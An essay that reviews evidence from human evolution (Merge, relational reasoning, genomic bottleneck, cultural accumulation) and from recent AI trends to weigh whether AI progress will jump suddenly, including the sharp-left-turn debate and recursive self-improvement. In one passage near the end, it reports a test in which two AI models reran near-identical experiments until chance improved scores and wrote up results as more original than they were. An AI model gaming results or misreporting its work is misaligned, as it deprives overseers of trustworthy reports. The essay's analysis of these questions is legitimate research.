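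De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, find that the most probable route to a large fitness benefit is a moderate number of moderately useful mutations. A mutation with a huge benefit is more likely to take over once it exists, but such mutations are extremely rare. If helpful mutations raise fitness by 1% on average, and larger benefits are exponentially rarer, a mutation worth 20% is about 17 times as likely to take over as one worth 1%, but it arises about 180 million times less often. It is therefore about ten million times less likely to arise and spread. Tiny steps are also a less probable route, because reaching the same total benefit would take many of them.

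This argument is strong if both routes were open. It doesn't work against someone who believes that Merge has no useful intermediate stages, because the improbable mutation would then be the only route. Our existence isn't evidence against such luck, at least for people who reject SIA. The dispute therefore depends on whether something less than Merge is useful, and it probably is. A person who could combine words into pairs, but not into larger units, could still say far more than someone limited to single words. The bonobo's understanding of differences in word order also suggests that some of the necessary abilities are older than our species.

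Genetics hasn't settled the matter either. If Merge arose only in *Homo sapiens*, the mutation must be one that Neanderthals lacked, which excludes the changes in FOXP2 and ARHGAP11B. According to Tajima and colleagues, only 61 protein changes are found in all or nearly all living people but not in Neanderthals or Denisovans. The mutation could also lie outside the genes, in DNA that regulates them, where there are many more candidates. Nobody has connected any of these candidates to Merge.

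### Relations, mental programs and sequences

Other theories propose a change that affects more than language. *Darwin's Mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but that only people reason about relations between relations. The standard test shows a pair of identical shapes, AA, and asks the subject to choose between BB and CD. Neither option contains an A, so the subject has to match the relation "same" in AA with the relation "same" in BB.

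Penn and colleagues argue that many apparent successes by animals have simpler explanations. For instance, an animal shown sixteen identical pictures or sixteen different ones can respond to how varied the display looks without having any idea of sameness. They also describe a computer model that keeps "John loves Mary" distinct from "Mary loves John" by having units that represent an object fire at the same moment as units that represent its role. A change in the timing of neural signals might be a fairly small change to a circuit, though nobody knows whether this separates people from apes.

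Crows have since passed the test with pairs. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) trained two crows to match items of the same color, shape or number. The crows then matched relations between pairs without training on that task. Matching "same" with "same" is far simpler than seeing that an atom is in some ways like a solar system, so there could still be a large difference between humans and other animals. But the results make it harder to argue that relational reasoning is a single ability that an animal either has or lacks.

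*Symbols and mental programs* (Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people store patterns as short programs. A square could be stored as "draw a line and turn right, four times", which takes less memory than a list of four corners. An irregular shape has no such short description. If people think this way and other animals don't, only people should find regular shapes easier than irregular ones.

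In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021), Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues showed people and baboons six four-sided figures on a screen. Five had the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and the sixth had one corner out of place. People found the odd one much more easily when the other five were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. This was true of French adults, preschool children, and Himba adults in Namibia who had little or no schooling. Baboons learned to pick the odd one out of other sets of pictures, but regularity gave them no such advantage. A neural network trained to recognize objects predicted the baboons' errors well, but explaining the human errors required a model that used properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

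This impressive contrast between people and baboons doesn't extend to all other animals. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) gave two crows a similar task, and the crows did better with regular shapes. Since baboons are more closely related to us than crows are, either crows evolved this sensitivity separately or baboons have it too and the task didn't reveal it. Neither explanation requires crows to think in programs. They might just be sensitive to right angles, which would also weaken the case that people's success on this task comes from mental programs.

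Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, look for the difference between humans and other apes in memory for order, which an animal needs before it can learn grammar or a long recipe. This was the study in which bonobos failed to tell color sequences apart, while people learned to do so almost immediately. But apes may do better when the order has an obvious purpose, as with the chimpanzee that learned the order of a paper towel and a reward.

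Recordings from monkeys also suggest that nonhuman animals have at least some memory for order. In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained two macaques to reproduce short sequences of locations on a screen. Groups of neurons held the first, second and third locations in separate patterns of activity. The monkeys needed a lot of training, but their brains could evidently represent order. If apes' brains can too, evolution may only have had to make an existing mechanism larger, more reliable or easier to use with new material.

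Each of these theories identifies something people do far better than other animals, but that some animal has managed in a simple form. This evidence fits a gradual improvement at least as well as a new mechanism. A gradual improvement could still have had a sudden effect, as in Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, where a little more memory allowed a learner to discover rules. No experiment has yet traced a path from any of the human genes to any of these mental abilities.

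### From a short edit to a simple algorithm

Even if a few mutations accounted for most of the difference between people and apes, this wouldn't show that general intelligence depends on a simple algorithm, short enough for someone to stumble on. The number of mutations needed depends on what was already in place in the ancestral brain.

Small genetic changes can have large effects on the brain because development amplifies them. Going from a chimpanzee's 6.5 billion cortical neurons to a human's 16.3 billion takes only about 1.3 extra doublings. A mutation that makes progenitors divide once more before they become neurons could therefore add billions of neurons and trillions of connections. The mutation doesn't need to specify any of these, because the genome already contains the instructions for making neurons and placing them in the cortex.

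Describing a human brain from scratch takes a great deal of information, though describing how it differs from an ape brain may take very little. The mutations are evidence only of how little the difference takes. Similarly, a programmer can write Merge in one line, but only in a programming language that already has ways to store, label and retrieve things. A brain needs those abilities too, as well as concepts worth combining, and hundreds of millions of years of evolution went into both.

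The genes show signs of this preparation. Ape lineages had been duplicating the ancestor of NOTCH2NL for millions of years before the loss of four DNA letters gave humans a working protein. ARHGAP11B seems to have done little for the cortex until a single letter changed. The same edits would not have had these effects in an animal without the duplicated genes. Knowing that a short edit was enough might help someone who already had an ape-level system, but it would be of little use to anyone else.

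A small genetic change can also be rare. A given letter of DNA mutates to a particular other letter in about four of every billion copies. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies of the genome, so this mutation occurs about once every 12,500 generations. Even if the new letter raises fitness by 1%, it dies out by chance 98% of the time, so the expected wait for one that spreads is 625,000 generations, or about 16 million years. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* estimates an effective population size of 198,000 for the last common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, which would shorten the wait to about 800,000 years.

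If two particular DNA letters help only in combination, one of them has to spread by luck first. The expected wait for this four-bit edit in the smaller population is around 3 billion years, more than half the time that Earth will be habitable. If any of a thousand different single-letter changes would have worked equally well, the wait would fall from 16 million years for one particular letter to 16,000 years.

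How lucky the human lineage was therefore depends on how many different genetic changes could have produced a similar improvement. We can't learn that by sequencing one successful species. The dates allow for about one hard step since the split from chimpanzees, and that step could have been as small as a change of three DNA letters.

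## What carries over from human evolution to AI progress

Even if a few small changes turned an ape's brain into a human one, using them to forecast AI requires deciding what they correspond to in AI development. They might be like the last stretch of a single training run, or like a new idea about how to train. People who disagree about whether AI will improve suddenly often choose different analogies, so they draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about human evolution.

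### Matching the parts

Cotra's evolution anchor treats evolution as one enormous training run. Selection adjusts genomes a little at a time, as training adjusts the connections in a network. The main alternative is to compare evolution with AI researchers, who try designs and training methods and keep what works. In that comparison, a training run corresponds to one lifetime of learning, and culture to the training data.

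| In nature | If evolution is like training | If evolution is like research |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | The finished model's connections | The program that sets up and trains a model |
| Lifetime of learning | What a model picks up while people use it | A training run |
| Culture | Whatever models pass on to each other | Training data |
| Change from ape to human | The last 1% of a training run | A revised training method |
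| Where a jump would appear | Within a run | Between one model and the next |

The main reason to prefer the comparison with research comes from *A critique of pure learning* (2019), in which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, and a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so a full list would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The limit doesn't affect the worm *C. elegans*, since a list of its 7,500 synapses would fit in 8 kilobytes.

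So the human genome can supply only rules for growing a brain and for learning. In this respect, it resembles the short program that trains a language model, rather than the finished model, where training has set each connection separately.

Zador concluded that many animal abilities are innate. A foal can stand within hours of birth, so its genome must contain compact rules that produce useful wiring. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), he and his colleagues compressed the connections of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude. Without further training, networks rebuilt from the compressed version did almost as well on some tasks as fully trained ones. Evolution therefore did some of what training does in AI, so neither column of the table fits exactly.

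The forecast depends heavily on the choice of column. If evolution is like training, the largest known training run is still 14 orders of magnitude short of evolution's total compute. If a lifetime is like training, AI training runs passed the human total years ago. At Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times. (Cotra's lifetime anchor is much higher, because she expected early AI to learn less efficiently than a brain.) On this comparison, AI's remaining shortcomings must be due to its methods or its data. If evolution is like research, the forecast depends on how many more ideas researchers have to try, and nobody knows how to estimate that from the number of generations in ape evolution.

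If culture corresponds to data, better data should help a great deal, and it does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using combinations of the publicly known training recipes and text datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two improvements were mostly independent.

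Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's total, and they suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models. The parallel with culture is also loose, because much of the gain came from better filtering of web pages, which is more like giving a student a good reading list than like a civilization learning something new.

### The gap that culture closed

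The AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued that human evolution gives us no evidence about sudden progress in AI. He disputes the predicted "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities would suddenly improve in many fields at once and the methods for keeping it safe would stop working. People who expect this often say that evolution slowly built a much faster learner, the human brain, which then outpaced it, and that training might also produce a learner that outpaces training.

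Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that individual brains improved smoothly, and that human abilities jumped when people found a way to pass on more of what they learned. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry anything forward, and selection changes them slightly once per generation. A brain that makes two small updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn, and a brain update counts for as much as a generation of selection, then culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

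AI developers don't discard anything comparable. They put most of their computation into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small ones and deleting the results. New models usually start from scratch, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old work would gain little. If each generation used ten times as much computation as the one before, all earlier models together would have used only 11% as much as the newest. Pope concludes that AI would make a sudden gain like the human one only if developers wasted computation on a scale no sensible developer would accept.

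The arithmetic is a problem for part of this account. If culture had been 100,000 times as fast as genes from the start, one generation of cultural change would have matched 2 million years of selection. But stone tools stayed crude for well over a million years. Early hominins must have passed on far less than a ten-thousandth of what they learned, or passed on very little that was both new and useful. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls his version of evolutionary history misleading. Other animals also keep some of what earlier generations learned, as the chimpanzees with the peanut machine did. None of them went on to make rapid progress as humans did, so retaining a little knowledge across generations is evidently not enough.

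AI also loses some of what it learns, though not during training. A model that spends hours on a task can learn a lot about it, but most of that knowledge is lost when the task ends unless someone saves notes or trains a later model on the record. A good way to keep this knowledge would close a gap like the one Pope describes. The gain might be much smaller than it was for humans, since thousands of copies of a model probably learn many of the same things, but Pope's comparison between training runs doesn't rule it out.

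The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the conclusion goes too far. He says that explaining one event in human history doesn't justify ignoring evolution altogether, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope replies that evolution and AI development have different causes, so the outcome of one is no guide to the other, however similar they look.

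That answer is incomplete because culture doesn't explain the whole difference between apes and people. Apes raised by people have access to human culture and still learn much less than children, so something about the brain had to change as well. Pope's mechanism doesn't show whether that change was gradual.

### Large returns or a new target

Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the opposite reading since a 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson. He develops it in most detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper about how much additional intelligence each additional unit of effort produces. Hominin evolution is his main evidence that these returns don't shrink quickly. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although the later improvement was at least as impressive. He also argues that selection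 only enlarges a brain when extra neurons become worth the energy they use, so the growth of hominin brains suggests that the way those brains worked was improving too.

The argument extends from human evolution to AI through feedback. Hominins could not redesign their own brains, so greater intelligence did not make the next mutation any better. An AI that improves AI designs would make the next improvement easier to find. Yudkowsky expects that if the returns on improvements were good enough for blind selection to make steady progress, they would be explosive with this feedback. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares add that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that AI could likewise cross a threshold without anyone knowing beforehand where it was.

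The evidence from brain growth has other explanations. Extra neurons can become more useful because there is more to learn from others, or easier to fuel because cooking provides more energy, without any improvement in how the brain works. The timing argument also assumes that selection for intelligence was about equally strong throughout, which nobody has measured.

Paul Christiano disputes that assumption in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Apes were selected for surviving and reproducing, which depended only slightly on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made an ape far better at technology, but there was little selection for them. People are also better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin than at technology. Selection also can't favor a change for benefits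 that only come later, and an individual who passes on useful knowledge gets only a small part of the benefit to the group.

AI developers, by contrast, constantly try to improve useful abilities because they can sell them. If a simple change would make a model much better at science, someone has probably been looking for it for years. Christiano therefore expects a somewhat weaker AI to transform the economy before an extremely powerful one exists. His test is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

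The guppies that quickly evolved larger brains under direct selection give his argument a little support. But AI developers don't select directly for everything they want either. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model only learns to predict the next piece of text, and its ability to write software or prove theorems is partly a by-product. In later stages, developers train for these abilities more directly. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that companies already measure and reward, and weaker for any they don't yet know how to test.

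It also implies that progress could be sudden if developers began rewarding something they had neglected, because they might find years' worth of easy improvements at once.

### How far up the scale people are

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky in 2008 that people dominate the planet because they share innovations, and that most growth comes from many small improvements spread over many people. Magnus Vinding builds on this view in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), arguing that the step from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having both can happen only once. Better theories and machines will follow, but nothing can again go from having no physics to having physics. He adds that most of that step took place between early humans and modern ones, not between chimpanzees and early humans.

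Vinding also questions the popular view that the least and most intelligent people are close together on a long scale of intelligence, with chimpanzees just below them and AI soon to be far above. In chess, a beginner has a rating of about 300, the best player ever reached 2,882, and estimates for perfect play are around 3,600. The gap between a beginner and the best player is therefore more than three times the gap between the best player and perfect play. Computers needed over four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from novice to champion.

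Chess has a highest possible level of play, and science may not, so we can't infer from chess that the distance at the top is short in science too. The long crossing of the human range is a more useful comparison, but its length also varies between fields. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long the software tasks that a model completes half the time would take a human. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis of these estimates, this length was growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, models would go from half-hour tasks to five-hour tasks in a year.

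Acquiring culture may not be the only step of its kind. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion, suggests several others that people can't take, such as copying an expert in minutes or never losing that expert to old age. One participant replies that doing something much better may still matter less than doing it at all, which humans do and chimpanzees barely do. Nobody has a way to measure in advance how much such a step would matter.

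If culture made most of the difference, language models have already had their equivalent of it. They began with a large part of what people have written, while hominins had to accumulate their culture from nothing. Another participant in the discussion doubts that today's programs and chips would have been much use in 1950, before there was an internet to train on. On the cultural view, then, progress should be rapid while models absorb what people know and slower once they have to discover things themselves, unless they become good at that too.

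### A simple algorithm still to come

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't found. He rejects the idea that language models show how general intelligence will arrive. People invented language, farming and science without anyone to copy from, which he takes as a sign that their ability comes from the algorithm and not from the data. He expects that once researchers find the algorithm, they will need very little additional work to get from an unimpressive program to one far beyond human ability, on a modest amount of hardware.

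Someone who accepts this view will give the progress of language models almost no weight, because the trend that matters hasn't started. The evolutionary evidence for the view is mixed. Mice and elephants also have a cortex, and if it runs much the same algorithm as ours, the algorithm alone isn't enough for science. An early brain-like AI might therefore be no more capable than a mouse. Byrnes can reply that engineers could enlarge it in weeks, whereas evolution had to solve the problems of feeding a larger brain and giving birth to it. But people also needed billions of lifetimes to get from stone tools to physics, and how much fast computers could shorten that process is a separate guess.

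### Steady scaling and reasoning models

The average performance of language models improved steadily for a long time. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates from more than 200 evaluations between 2012 and 2023 that better training methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 2 to 22 months. OpenAI could also predict some of GPT-4's results from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Those predictions would have failed if the results had depended on an unseen threshold in between.

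Humans have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. Tripling both a model's size and its training data multiplies the training computation by nine, so a hundredfold increase, typical of the step between early GPT generations, covers about two such triplings. If tripling a network's size were usually enough for a change like the one from ape to human, each of those generations should have brought at least one such change. They brought large improvements, but none produced a model that took over most human work.

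The clearest break in the record came in 2024 with reasoning models. These models write out long chains of intermediate work before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, has a capability score of 127, while the reasoning model o3 has 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

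This is the best example in AI of what Yudkowsky has in mind, a large gain without a better base model. It sped up progress more than it produced a sudden leap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its general index rose 90% faster from April 2024 on, and that METR's task lengths grew 40% faster from October 2024 on. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures showed no acceleration. That measure allows a model only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Christiano's view predicts this pattern, in which abilities improve fastest where developers concentrate their efforts.

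How sudden a gain looks also depends on the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI, so a small improvement can take a model from completing 3-minute tasks to completing 30-minute ones. The same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger improvement. This problem is worse for the hominin record, because people usually compare chimpanzees and humans by their achievements, and nobody knows how much more ability it takes to build a moon rocket than to fish for termites with a stick.

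### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that look much more like a jump. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models predict unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction.

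*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The typical probability given to each correct piece of text therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Under ordinary scaling laws, we would have expected a slowdown.

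The commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the break came after OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the break shows that progress can come suddenly when something has held it back, which is also how Pope explains the human jump. It doesn't show that one small idea had a huge effect.

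Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The models still became far more useful, mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. He also relays a warning that a change in how OpenAI's models divide up text may distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that the test set is small.

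In 2026, loss and ability diverged in the other direction, with a sharp downward break in loss but no matching break in general capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the corresponding curve for Anthropic and stresses that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

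A jump in one measure doesn't necessarily mean a jump in what a model can do. It is also hard to predict what a given improvement in loss will bring. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This supports his claim that thresholds are hard to foresee, but not his claim that they are large.

### AI that improves AI

Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible by two routes unrelated to evolution. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new data that makes them more capable. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the research feedback loop, and by late 2026 there was direct evidence about it.

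Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics chips, without internet access, to beat a strong existing method for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a recent human invention, unknown to both models, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain in the same training time, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were.

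Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still didn't match it. So carrying out the idea was hard, as well as coming up with it. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly, but it is good evidence that AI couldn't yet replace researchers at this kind of work in October 2026.

Even so, AI may already be speeding up research a great deal. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation that found Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributes most of the continuing speedup to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative.

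Cotra estimates how much more research work it would take to double the pace of AI progress, which comes from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and contributed between a third and a half of earlier progress, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation doesn't speed up, the work has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

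These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's test if most progress doesn't depend on inventing new methods. Patel and Han mention a suggestion that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in data by trial and error. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes a similar division of labor, in which AI agents write code and run experiments while people set priorities and judge the results.

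Anthropic's speedup may instead have been the same gain from reasoning that OpenAI had made earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in a November 2026 comment that each company sped up only once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If the gain came from reasoning, Cotra's calculation explains a speedup that AI researchers didn't cause. Continued acceleration would point to a feedback loop, since the gain from a single new method should not compound.

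### What one lineage can add

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that large thresholds are normal on the way to general intelligence. You also think a short, dramatic last stage in human evolution had a 90% chance of occurring if large thresholds are normal, and a 45% chance if they aren't, since culture or a change in selection could also produce one. The human record then doubles the odds, raising your 20% to 33%.

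But this probably overstates the evidence. Anyone who can read about evolution belongs to a species that accumulated culture, and culture, once established, changes much faster than genes. Such a species would nearly always find a sudden rise at the end of its history, whether or not its brain crossed a threshold. If that raises the 45% to 80%, your final figure is only about 22%. Some evidence remains, because the selection effect doesn't guarantee that the brain itself would change so little, but nobody can say exactly how much.

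Using humans as the example exaggerates the effect of intelligence in another way. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than leopards but don't dominate them. Crows, elephants and octopuses all became more capable than their ancestors without anything like a takeoff. An estimate of what usually happens when brains improve should include these animals too.

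The AI record also has weaknesses. Successive models share most of their design and data, so a dozen of them provide far less evidence than a dozen independent cases would, and none shows what happens once AI can do all of its own research. Still, researchers can change one part of a training method and run it again, which nobody can do with hominin evolution. For systems like today's, a few well-controlled comparisons between models are better evidence about the next model than anything in the fossil record.

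The human case is more useful for suggesting what to test. Developers can measure whether a model keeps what it learns on one task and passes it on to other copies. They can also train a model directly on abilities that may have been neglected and see how quickly those abilities improve. If either produced a large gain from little computation, a jump like ours would be more likely, and researchers could examine why.

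The fossils matter more for an AI system unlike any language model. If Byrnes is right that the cortex runs a simple algorithm, existing trends won't show how fast an AI using that algorithm would improve, and animals with a cortex are the closest examples available. Their history gives some support to a sudden rise in ability, but only one of the thousands of mammal species developed science.
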